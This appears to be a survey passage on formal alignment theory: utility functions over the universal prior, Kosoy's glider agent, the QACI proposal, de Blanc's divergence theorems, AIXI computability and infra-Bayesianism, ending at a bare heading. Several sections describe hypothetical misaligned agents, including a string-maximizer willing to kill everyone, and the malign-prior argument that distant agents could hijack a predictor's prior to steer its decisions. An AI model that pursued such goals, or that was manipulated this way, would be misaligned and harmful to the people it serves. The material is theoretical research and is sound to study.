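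A point of view can be a program that simulates the universe, reads the data at a particular location and prints it. Suppose the simulation takes 1,000 bits and specifying the location takes 200. If the program prints the paperclip string, it adds $2^{-1200}$ to the string's weight. Each extra bit halves this amount, so one copy in a location that takes 180 bits to specify adds as much weight as about a million copies in locations that take 200. The agent would therefore want to put copies where short programs can find them. It might store the string in memory chips instead of making any paperclips.

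The instructions must also specify how to turn the physical state of a chip into bits. Readers disagreed about how long this part would be, and one of them later conceded having imagined a universe containing only the chip. Longer instructions reduce the agent's influence on the weight without removing it, and an agent that cares about nothing else will still pursue a gain of $2^{-1200}$. The bigger difficulty is that these instructions determine which physical arrangements the agent prefers, even though the designer never chose them.

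Similar arithmetic affects Slepnev's "healthy balance" between a paperclip string $A$ and a staple string $B$, in which the agent minimizes the difference in their weights, $|P(A) - P(B)|$. Suppose a 300-bit program prints $A$ and a 310-bit program prints $B$, without simulating any universe. These programs add about $2^{-300}$ and $2^{-310}$ to the strings' weights, which the agent can't change. If it can shift either weight by only about $2^{-1200}$, it can't bring them close to equality, so it will make as many staples as it can and destroy any paperclips it finds. The balance would work better with long strings that have no pattern. If the shortest program that prints such a string directly takes 5,000 bits, copies in the physical world account for nearly all of the string's weight.

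Slepnev called the idea scary because well-meaning people might be tempted to work out which descriptions of a human brain correspond to happiness and ask an AI to raise the weight of those strings. Slepnev thought this could succeed and might turn out better than an AI built with no regard for human values, but would still lose much of what people value. Like AIXI, the proposed agent would be willing to kill everyone, though Slepnev considered it less likely to sabotage itself by mining its own processor for silicon. The proposal is easy to state and dangerous because the designer has to choose only a string and a universal computer.

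### Gliders in any universe

A single string can describe a shape but specifies little about how something should behave over time. Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* extends its agent's preference for gliders to every universe where a Game of Life might be running.

In the Game of Life, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Since a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours, an agent's influence spreads by at most one cell per step. Kosoy fixes a region $V$ of space and time that contains everything the agent could affect.

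To let the agent care about other universes, Kosoy starts from Tegmark's Level IV. It is unclear how to define a collection of all mathematical models, so Kosoy uses the set of infinite binary sequences instead, weighted by the universal prior. This leaves out some universes that no program can compute. An encoding $f$ then pairs every history of $V$ with exactly one sequence. The histories include those that break the rules of the Game of Life, since otherwise most sequences would have no history to match. One can write the extended utility of a sequence $x$ as

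$$U(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \big[\, n_t(h) - \alpha\, b_t(h) \,\big], \qquad h = f^{-1}(x),$$

where

- $h$ is the history of the grid that one gets by decoding $x$;
- $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less;
- $n_t(h)$ is the number of gliders at step $t$ among the cells that obey the rules;
- $b_t(h)$ is the number of cells in $V$ at step $t$ that break the rules;
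- $\alpha$ is a positive constant that sets the penalty for each such cell.

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a step with three gliders and no broken cells contributes $3\beta^t$, and a step with five gliders and 30 broken cells contributes $2\beta^t$. The agent therefore gains nothing from a sequence that displays pictures of gliders on a grid that ignores the rules. Occasional errors by a real computer running the Game of Life reduce utility only a little. The total is also bounded, because an agent that starts from one cell can affect at most $(2t+1)^2$ cells after $t$ steps, which grows much more slowly than $\beta^t$ shrinks.

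An agent that has discovered a theory of physics faces a further mismatch, since the theory describes the universe in its own code and $U$ expects the code $f$. Kosoy, writing as Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, adds a sum over short programs that convert one code into the other. Apart from constants that do not depend on the agent's policy, the value of a policy is approximately

$$\sum_{r} 2^{-|r|}\; E_T\big[\,U(r(x))\,\big],$$

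where $T$ is the physical theory, $x$ is a universe as $T$ describes it, $r$ is a conversion program and $|r|$ is its length in bits. $E_T$ averages over the universes that the theory allows, on the supposition that the agent follows the policy. The conversion programs must be cheap to run, so that an agent with limited computing power can treat the original and converted descriptions as nearly the same thing.

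A 20-bit converter that turns the theory's description into a readable Game of Life would get a weight of about one in a million. A converter that finds gliders in the random motion of atoms in a rock would have to contain most of the glider history itself. If this took 10,000 bits, its weight would be $2^{-10000}$, so the agent would have almost no reason to care about rocks. Kosoy compares the sum to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which all possible decodings of the universe count, except that here complicated decodings count for less.

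For human preferences, Kosoy would replace the Game of Life with the model of reality that people are born with or acquire in early childhood, which mostly contains people, their emotions and their interactions. An agent built this way would care about anything with a short translation into those terms, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains. But someone would first have to write the model down, which would be difficult because a person is much harder to define than a glider.

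One reader doubted that the shortest programs would contain anything as convenient as a Game of Life, since they would probably describe only the lowest level of physics. The reader suggested giving candidate models of the universe access to a simulator of the game, with little penalty for using it. One could then find gliders by looking at how the best model used the simulator. The reader admitted that this approach had serious flaws. For example, if cosmic rays sometimes disturb a real computer, the best model might include its own slightly different simulator instead of using the one provided.

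### How much the encoding can change

Kosoy claims that changing the encoding alters the weights by a factor of at most about $2^K$. This follows from adding a translator to a program. Suppose an $n$-bit program prints a grid history in one code, and a $K$-bit translator converts that code to another. Together they make a program of about $n + K$ bits that prints the history in the second code, so each history keeps at least about $2^{-K}$ of its weight. A translator in the opposite direction limits how much weight a history can gain.

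Kosoy gives three codes as examples. The first writes 0 for a cell that is off and 1 for one that is on. The second reverses this. In the third, a cell is on if the sequence up to that point contains an odd number of 1s. The bits 01101 then stand for different cells in each:

| Code | Cells |
|---|---|
| First | off, on, on, off, on |
| Second | on, off, off, on, off |
| Third | off, on, off, off, on |

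The agent's action leads to a very different sequence in each code, but it has much the same effect on the number of gliders.

A reader described how to build a code that makes the agent respond to sensory data $s$ with some silly action $a(s)$. The agent never knows everything about its world, so there are nearly always infinitely many possible worlds that fit $s$ and in which $a(s)$ is the best action. The code gives those worlds shorter descriptions, and therefore more weight. The code needs to be only slightly longer than the rule $a$.

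Suppose $s$ occurs in two worlds. Going left adds a glider in the first, and going right adds one in the second. If an ordinary code gives the first world 1,000 times as much weight, the agent goes left. A code that describes the second world in 12 fewer bits multiplies that world's weight by 4,096, so the agent goes right.

In prediction, evidence limits the effect of a bad factor of $2^K$ to about $K$ errors, because a predictor that follows the majority of the weight loses at least half of the total with every mistake. But $s$ occurs in both glider worlds, so no observation could show the agent that it cares about the wrong one.

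Kosoy replied that a universal computer that forced the same silly action would be about as complicated as the code, but a critic can reasonably object to both choices. *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*, which continues Kosoy's work on intelligence metrics, treats excessive sensitivity to the choice of universal computer as a defect and proposes a repair. Whoever picks $f$ is choosing part of the agent's values and has to take as much care as with the rest of them. Kosoy and Appel's later theory also has a glider example, but it refers to computations that the physical universe runs.

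### Letting a person supply the values

A later approach has the agent find a person and use that person's answer to a question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, develop such a method at the AI safety organisation Orthogonal. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". The method works roughly as follows:

1. The designers store a question on a computer as a string of bits. They also prepare two large files of observations, one before the question and one after it. The files might contain much of the internet and the AI's own source code.
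2. A mathematical formula ranges over possible universes, giving simpler ones more weight, and looks for moments at which the two files and the question exist in the right order.
3. To locate a string, the formula considers pairs of programs. One program separates the state of the world into the string and everything else, and the other puts the parts back together. Pairs that are simple and fast count for more.
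4. The second program can then insert another question of the same length, which produces the state of a world where the computer contained that question.
5. The formula follows this altered world forward in time and looks for an answer that carries a special signature.
6. It reads the answer as a mathematical function that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI looks for an action with a high score.

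These steps define a number for each action, just as `world()` defines a constant. The AI does not have to carry out the steps, and instead makes its best guess about which action has the highest number.

The pairs of programs address the memory-chip problem that Slepnev's readers raised. A description of how to read a certain laptop's memory may be long, but the formula counts it only once. Each search then has to specify only a date and a range of memory.

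*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that strings connected to a human are an easier target than physical objects. To build an agent that maximizes diamonds, someone would have to define a diamond in a way that still holds if our understanding of physics changes. With QACI, a person who wanted diamonds could ask for them in the answer. The drawback is that this person gains power over what the AI does.

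The designers still have to supply a lot, including the observations, a way to weight possible universes and a function that generates signatures. People must be able to compute the signature function, but it must require too much computation for the AI. Leake and Persson suggest that it might require a quantum computer while the AI has only ordinary ones. The search might also fail to find the right strings. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that a program for extracting a string will return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the correct answers will agree with one another often enough to be distinguished from the wrong ones.

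### Agents that influence the universal prior

Strings planted on purpose are a bigger worry than garbage. Leake and Persson's formula favors the matching moments that are closest in time, so that attackers elsewhere cannot take over the search by producing their own copies of the question. Paul Christiano raised the possibility of such attackers in a 2016 argument about the universal prior.

Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument. A program for a lawful universe can be very short, and some of these universes will eventually contain agents with preferences, who gain increasing control over their surroundings. The program also needs a rule for what to print. In the Game of Life, it might print the state of one cell at regular intervals, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even. Agents who guess the rule can control what the program prints and so influence the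 universal prior.

They would do this to affect the decisions of anyone who uses the prior to make predictions. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's description of the first step as "getting our foot in the door". According to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the agents pick outputs that they can influence with few resources, taking into account what other civilizations are trying to influence. They also decide which predictors to target. A predictor is a better target if its version of the prior gives their universe more weight and if they would gain more from corrupting its predictions.

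Suppose the correct explanation of a predictor's data needs 1,000 bits to specify the universe and 300 bits to locate the data in it. Agents might live in a universe that needs only 200 bits, with an output rule that needs 50. Their program is 1,050 bits shorter, so it has more weight than the correct explanation if the probability that they imitate this predictor's data, rather than someone else's, is greater than $2^{-1050}$. They can raise that probability by concentrating on predictors who make important decisions.

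Christiano's argument is about predictors that can be misled, but it also applies to agents whose utility depends on the universal prior. Kosoy's glider agent gives utility to every sequence in proportion to its weight, including sequences that other agents control. Those agents could fill a sequence with gliders only if they predict that the glider agent will do something for them, much as Omega hands out money in counterfactual mugging. Slepnev's paperclip agent would itself try to influence the prior, and might have to compete with agents that want to give other strings more weight.

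*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nobody can compute the universal prior, so no being inside a program can use it exactly or simulate somebody who does. It is therefore unclear what searching for universes that use it would involve. The objection is strong against agents who need to simulate their targets exactly but weaker against agents who only reason about them, since Slepnev's agent can try to raise a string's weight without computing that weight. The malign prior argument still needs a predictor whose approximation of the prior is good enough to include programs that run whole civilizations, and a predictor with little computing power might never include them.

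## When expected utility over all programs converges and can be computed

Kosoy's glider agent averages its utility over every program. A finite list of halting programs always has a finite expected utility, but a sum over infinitely many programs can grow without limit or keep oscillating, which leaves the agent with no expected utilities to compare.

### Large outputs from short programs

Suppose the utility of a program is the number it returns. A program of $n$ bits has weight $2^{-n}$, so it adds $2^{-n}$ times its output to the sum. If a 100-bit program returns $2^{1000}$, it adds $2^{900}$.

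Let $b(n)$ be the largest number that any program of at most $n$ bits returns. This function grows faster than every computable function. For any computable function $f$ and any particular $n$, we can write a program that returns $f(n) + 1$. The program contains the code for $f$, which has some fixed length $c$, and the number $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Once $n is large enough, $c + 2\log_2 n$ is less than $n$, so the program has fewer than $n$ bits and $b(n)$ is at least $f(n) + 1$.

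With $f(n) = 4^n$, for every large $n$ some program of at most $n$ bits returns more than $4^n$ and adds more than $2^{-n} \times 4^n = 2^n$ to the sum. The terms are therefore unbounded, and the sum diverges. The sum also diverges for a utility that grows very slowly with the output. If the utility is $\log_2 \log_2$ of the output, for example, setting $f(n) = 2^{2^{4^n}}$ again gives terms above $2^n$.

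When all the utilities are positive, every choice has infinite expected utility. When there are also huge negative utilities, the running total can swing back and forth in ever larger steps, so it has no limit.

### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a more general result. His agent has tried finitely many inputs on an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and is considering a new input. He makes three assumptions:

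- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- The probability of each of these functions is at least some positive amount that a program can calculate from the function's code.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded, computable function of the output.

The expected utility of the new input is then a series with infinitely many terms of absolute value at least 1, so it does not converge. Bounded utility functions always have convergent expected utilities, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

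The proof converts any program that returns a large number into a hypothesis that fits the data. The hypothesis gives the known results for the old inputs and, for the new input, searches for the first output whose utility is at least that number. This conversion is computable, so a computable function limits how fast the probabilities can shrink, but the numbers grow like $b(n)$. Collecting more data does not help, because one can always build hypotheses that fit the new data too.

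De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly and has a utility function on infinite sequences of perceptions. He calls the function computably unbounded from above if a program can compute a lower bound on a sequence's utility from the beginning of the sequence, and if these lower bounds have no upper limit. The count of green lights seen so far is an example. The expected utility of any policy is then either undefined or $+\infty$, and it is undefined if the function is also computably unbounded from below.

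The same problem arises with weights that shrink faster as programs get longer. In de Blanc's example, the $i$-th program in a list has a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. If the list runs from shortest to longest, an $n$-bit program comes at about position $2^n$, so its weight is about $2^{-2^n}$. But $b(n)$ also outgrows $2^{2^n}$, so the sum still diverges.

De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. He says that without this assumption, convergence would depend on the particular utility function. The utilities of Dai's agents do not depend only on perceptions, so the 2009 theorem does not apply to them directly. But the calculation with $b(n)$ does not involve perceptions, so it covers unbounded, computable utilities of a program's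 output.

He suggests three other ways to avoid the problem: a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function or a bounded one. His example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is unbounded but, he says, has a finite expected value. This is true for weights of $2^{-i}$, because the $i$-th program's output has a complexity of at most about $\log_2 i$, and the sum of $2^{-i}\log_2 i$ is finite.

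Under the universal prior, expected utility diverges if utility is proportional to the complexity of a program's output. For each $k$, some programs print $k$ given bits. Each needs about $2\log_2 k$ further bits to specify $k$, so together they have a weight proportional to $1/k^2$. Most of their outputs have a complexity of about $k$, so they add an amount proportional to $1/k$ to the expected utility. Over all $k$, these contributions add up to a multiple of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is infinite.

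### Ignoring programs that do not depend on the choice

An agent only has to compare its options, so it might not need the full sums. If it subtracts the value of B from the value of A one program at a time, it gets

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[u_i(A) - u_i(B)\big].$$

A program that returns the same number after A and after B adds nothing to this sum, however large the number is. But other programs do depend on the choice:

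```
def D():
    return N() if S(X) == "A" else 0
```

Here `N` is a short program that returns an enormous number. If D is 50 bits longer than `N`, its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{50}$, but this factor is the same for every `N`, and $b(n)$ soon makes up for it. The difference between A and B therefore has arbitrarily large terms. Another program rewards B instead and contributes equally extreme negative terms, so the sum does not converge.

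Pairing each program with its mirror image can make the agent's choice depend on how the programming language writes "A" and "B". If the two programs always have the same length, they cancel out. But if "A" takes one bit less to write than "B", the program that rewards A has twice the weight of its partner, and the sum of the pairs goes to $+\infty$. A language with a shorter "B" gives the opposite result.

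In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy compares the divergence to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small payment in exchange for a promised reward. The stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the tiny probability that the promise is true.

### Lotteries with unlimited prizes

The universal prior is not the only source of the trouble. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) considers preferences among lotteries without assuming that a utility function exists, or even that the preferences are complete or transitive. The first result shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

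- **Antisymmetry:** nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
- **Dominance:** replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

Suppose the prizes are worth 0, 3, 9, 27 and so on. In the lottery below, each replacement is better than the original prize. For example, an even chance of 0 or 9 is worth 4.5, which is more than 3.

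| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/4 | 3 | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/8 | 9 | even chance of 0 or 27 |
| 1/16 | 27 | even chance of 0 or 81 |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery still gives 0 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 9 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. The two lotteries are identical, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

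If losses are also unlimited, an even weaker dominance principle fails. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries is better than a fixed outcome if every lottery in the mixture is better than that outcome, and worse if every one is worse. Suppose a lottery gives +3 with probability 1/2, −9 with probability 1/4, +27 with probability 1/8, −81 with probability 1/16, and so on. If the prizes are grouped as (+3, −9), (+27, −81) and so on, every group is worse than nothing. If +3 is left alone and the rest are grouped as (−9, +27), (−81, +243) and so on, every group is better than nothing. The principle therefore implies that the lottery is both worse and better than nothing.

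Even indifference becomes inconsistent when the prizes are +2, −4, +8, −16 and so on, with the same probabilities. They contribute +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the expected value. Pairing the prizes starting from the first makes every pair worth zero, but pairing them starting from the second leaves over a ½ chance of +2.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities. Someone who keeps them could refuse to compare infinitely good lotteries, but would then be indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world. They could also ignore small probabilities, but mixing lotteries can push a probability below the cut-off and reverse a preference. For such a person, Christiano at first found it most appealing to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, but he later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

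A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* pointed out that unbounded utilities cause no trouble as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. For example, if a prize of $3^k$ has probability $4^{-k}$, the expected value is finite. But de Blanc's theorem implies that extreme outcomes are never unlikely enough for an agent that uses the universal prior and has a computable, unbounded utility function.

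### Approximating the sum from below

If every utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, the expected utility exists, because the weights sum to at most 1 and so the absolute values of the terms sum to at most $B$. Kosoy assumes a bounded utility function for this reason. But a sum can exist even if no program can compute it.

Suppose a program is worth 1 if it halts and 0 if it does not. The expected utility is then the total weight of all programs that halt, known as Chaitin's constant. Knowing this number to within $2^{-n}$ would be enough to determine whether any program of fewer than $n$ bits halts. One could run all programs in parallel until the ones that had halted accounted for all but $2^{-n}$ of the total. Any program of fewer than $n$ bits still running at that point would never halt, because its weight would push the total above its true value. Since no program can solve the halting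 problem, none can compute Chaitin's constant to arbitrary accuracy.

A program can still approximate the correct value from below by running every program a little at a time and adding the weight of each one that halts. The running total rises toward the correct value, but we can't tell from it how much is missing. If the total is 0.4 after a million steps, the final value could be 0.4001 or 0.9.

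This makes it hard to compare choices. Suppose the running totals are 0.40 for A and 0.38 for B. B may later overtake A, and A may then retake the lead. If the final values differ, the agent will eventually favour the better choice for good, but it won't know when this has happened.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a sequence of preliminary answers that converges to it. They argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate quantities that are not.

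AIXI does not meet it, for two reasons. One is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and ever closer estimates cannot confirm a tie. An agent that accepts any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best does not need to detect ties.

The other reason is that the usual definition of AIXI's value for an infinite future counts only rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to an endless future without further rewards. An agent that uses this definition chooses the second action. If it counts every reward it receives, it chooses the first. With that change, a version of AIXI that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value is limit computable.

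No version of AIXI is fully computable. If one were, an environment could simulate it and give it no reward until its action differed from the simulated one, then give it a reward of 1 forever. An agent following its program would get no reward and learn to expect none. But it gave this environment a positive prior weight $w$, so deviating would have an expected value of at least $w$, and its policy would not be optimal.

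Being updateless helps a little here. Updating means dividing by the probability of what the agent has observed. If the agent can approximate both the numerator and that probability only from below, its estimates of the ratio can rise or fall. Wyeth and Hutter point out that conditioning often makes approximation from below impossible, but that a policy that is best under the original probabilities remains best later, except in cases with probability 0. In their setting, the environment responds only to the agent's actual actions, but an updateless agent in Dai's theory also needs its mathematical intuition $M$ to judge what each policy would lead to.

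### Programs that stop printing

Kosoy's utility function applies to infinite sequences, but some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. Suppose the programs whose output begins with 01 have a total weight of 0.10, with 0.05 belonging to programs that print 010 and 0.03 to programs that print 011. The other 0.02 belongs to programs that print nothing after 01. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, because a program that has stopped printing may print another bit later.

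Wyeth and Hutter interpret histories that break off as either death or ignorance of what comes next, and both interpretations apply to this missing probability. Under the ignorance interpretation, they calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

The two interpretations can favour different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a ½ chance that the interaction ends before the agent is paid. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its size. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a $2^{-t}$ chance of receiving the payment at step $t$, so if the missing probability means death, it expects

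$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac23.$$

If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still pays 1 at every step, because the example allows no lower reward. This adds another 2/3:

| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The two columns would agree if the lowest possible reward were 0, because the worst continuation would then be worth the same as death.

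The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. One can approximate the expected utility of the best policy from below if utilities are continuous and nonnegative, and if both the utilities and the environment's probabilities can be approximated from below. This can fail under the death interpretation when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, however, that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

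A utility function on execution histories needs neither interpretation, because a program that runs silently forever has a history to which the designer can assign a utility directly. But the agent still cannot always tell whether the program will ever print again.

### The button that is never pressed

A bounded utility function can also cause problems, as in Kosoy's example of the agent that gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Writing 1 for a press and 0 for no press gives these histories:

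| History | First press | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1000… | step 1 | 1 |
| 0100… | step 2 | 1 |
| 0010… | step 3 | 1 |
| … | … | 1 |
| 0000… | never | 0 |

At each step, the agent can wait without losing anything, because it can still press the button later. If it reasons this way at every step, it never presses the button and gets 0, a problem called the procrastination paradox.

The condition that Kosoy uses to exclude this utility function is called upper semicontinuity. It requires that whenever histories $x_1, x_2, \dots$ converge to $x$, as the histories with later and later presses converge to 0000…,

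$$U(x) \;\ge\; \limsup_{n\to\infty} U(x_n).$$

The right side is the highest value that the utilities keep coming close to, however far one goes along the sequence. In the button example this value is 1, so the condition rules out a utility of 0 for never pressing. If the condition holds and no single delay lowers the utility, delaying forever cannot lower it either. Kosoy claims that this resolves the paradox in the exact form Yudkowsky gave it in 2013, but leaves out the proof.

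The button agent could have got the highest utility by pressing immediately, but in a similar example from Wyeth and Hutter, no policy is best. Pressing for the first time at step $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$, which is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, and never pressing gives 0. Whenever the agent plans to press, waiting one more step would give more utility. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists under full continuity, which rules out sudden rises in the limit as well as sudden drops.

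Kosoy allows a bounded utility function to rise suddenly. One reader doubted that a person who could live forever would have a bounded utility function. Kosoy suggested giving a life of $T$ years a utility of $1 - e^{-T/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant, and an endless life a utility of 2. If $\tau$ is 100, a life of 100 years has a utility of about 0.63 and one of 1,000 years about 0.99995. Living forever has more than twice the utility of any finite life, although the function is bounded. No program can compute this function, because no finite part of a history shows that a life will never end.

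### Utilities of events

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) opposes restrictions of this kind. It mainly argues against the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function on complete physical worlds. A program that computes such a function to within some margin reads only finitely many facts about the world before it outputs an answer, so the remaining facts together can change the utility only within that margin. Every computable utility function is therefore continuous, and an agent with one cannot simply want a button to be pressed at some time, no matter when.

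Demski proposes assigning utilities to events instead, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. An event is anything the agent can consider, such as "I press the button tomorrow", and it need not describe a complete world. If events E and F cannot both happen, the utilities must satisfy

$$U(E \text{ or } F) = \frac{P(E)\,U(E) + P(F)\,U(F)}{P(E) + P(F)}.$$

In Demski's version of the button problem, pressing is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. It can update these probabilities each day without examining an infinite history:

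| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Pressing now is worth 10, which is always better, so the agent presses the button immediately.

Kosoy was not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and argued that the calculation works only because the probabilities are so simple. Suppose someone picks a random program at the start, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any sequence of events over finitely many days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable, so no agent can compute the expected utility.

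Demski would have the agent use logical induction, which requires only that estimates be hard to exploit. The agent could then assign a utility to the event without knowing its exact probability. However, Demski concedes that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing it will eventually press it. Demski accepts this risk to avoid ruling out preferences that people may have.

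### How slowly the future loses weight

Kosoy's glider utility multiplies the value of step $t$ by $\beta^t$, which soon becomes tiny. But the agent's concern for the distant future falls much more slowly than $\beta^t$, because programs that start printing later also count.

If $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $t$, what happens at step $t$ keeps a weight of at least roughly $2^{-K(t)}$. Since about $2\log_2 t$ bits plus a constant are enough to describe any $t$, this weight is at least proportional to $1/t^2$:

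| Step | $\beta^t$ with $\beta = 1/2$ | $1/t^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | about $10^{-30}$ | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-301{,}030}$ | $10^{-12}$ |

Kosoy thinks that $2^{-K(t)}$ falls more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total. A coding argument supports this, at least up to a constant factor. If $f(t)$ is such a discount, one can design a code that describes step $t$ in about $\log_2(1/f(t))$ bits. Since $K(t)$ exceeds this length by at most a constant, $2^{-K(t)}$ is always at least some positive constant times $f(t)$.

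The weights $2^{-K(t)}$ sum to at most 1, so a bounded utility function still has an expected value. But an agent can no longer compute a point after which it can safely ignore every step. A program of at most $n$ bits returns the number $b(n)$, so step $b(n)$ has a weight of at least about $2^{-n}$. To keep its error below this level, the agent may have to consider steps as late as $b(n)$, which grows faster than any computable function of $n$.

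People often defend exponential discounting by saying that a delay should matter equally whenever it occurs. Kosoy finds this less persuasive here because every binary sequence has a definite beginning, so not all times are alike. Kosoy also argues that some penalty for remote places is necessary because utility would otherwise depend mainly on Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance and could vastly outnumber ordinary ones in a large enough universe. Dai agrees that some penalty is necessary but sees no reason for it to favour a far-off second with a short description over other seconds at a similar distance.

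### A device that seems to solve the halting problem

The universal prior includes only universes that a program can compute. Dai thought an agent should also give positive weight to uncomputable universes, and suggested replacing the universal computer in the prior's definition with a machine that has an oracle. Kosoy thought this was unnecessary because the agent is computable and cannot directly evaluate such universes.

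To test this, Kosoy imagined that people find an alien artefact that appears to be a halting oracle. They give it a program, and it returns 1 for "halts" or 0 for "never halts". Whenever they can prove the correct answer in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the artefact's output matches it. Kosoy argued that the simplest explanation is still that the artefact searches for proofs in ZFC, which is computable.

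Dai made the case harder by supposing that the artefact always answers within a fixed time and gives reasonable answers even where ZFC doesn't settle the question. Kosoy replied that the artefact might be using a theory stronger than ZFC. Dai answered that any formal theory leaves some programs unsettled, while the artefact always answers. With enough tests, people could rule out every simple theory, and a true oracle should look more and more likely unless the agent gave it a prior probability of zero.

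Kosoy then tried a different argument. An infinite sequence of answers S is testable if some program can read any infinite sequence and produce probabilities that converge to 1 if the sequence is S and to 0 otherwise. Kosoy claimed to have a proof that every testable sequence is computable. The answers of a true halting oracle are not computable, so no program could confirm the oracle in this sense.

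The agent would predict almost as well if it left true oracles out. Suppose people ask the artefact whether each of the first $2^{20}$ (about a million) programs on a list halts. A short program can reproduce all the correct answers if it knows how many of these programs halt. It runs them all until that many have stopped, and answers "never halts" for the rest. The count takes about 20 bits, and the length of the list takes about 10 more. An agent that uses the universal prior and follows the majority of the weight therefore makes at most about 30 mistakes in a million answers, plus a constant that depends on the programming language.

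This does not settle what the agent should care about. Dai observed that many mathematicians believe they are studying real objects when they reason about uncomputable structures, while Kosoy regards such structures as "imaginary" products of manipulating symbols. Dai accepted that Kosoy might be right, but wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built that view into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

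He also asked how an AI without probabilities for halting could decide, for example, whether to put resources into searching for a fast solution to a famously hard class of computing problems. Kosoy doubted that any computable quantity could count as the probability that a program halts, but thought the AI would not need such a probability. If the AI's utility function is upper semicontinuous, it only has to judge whether the search would succeed by some finite time, because a later success would not justify the resources used.

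## Loss functions over computational facts in infra-Bayesian physicalism

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel base an agent's preferences on which computations the physical universe runs and what those computations return. An agent that instead gives weight to every program has preferences about many programs that nobody ever runs. Kosoy and Appel use a loss function, which is like a utility function except that the agent tries to minimize it.

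The underlying theory of belief, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for agents that cannot fully describe their surroundings. Kosoy explained it in a podcast interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), where the two discussed an agent that sees one bit a day and has good hypotheses about the even days but none about the odd days. A Bayesian agent might assume that the odd-day bits are fair coin tosses. If only a third of them are 1s, this mistake can also stop the agent from learning the pattern on the even days.

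An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of probability distributions and judge each choice by its expected loss under the worst one. Suppose a bet loses 3 if tomorrow's bit is 1 and nothing otherwise, and the set contains every probability of a 1 from 0.2 to 0.6. The worst expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the agent would rather accept a certain loss of 1.5. This is called Knightian uncertainty, because the agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set.

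### Computational universes and physical states

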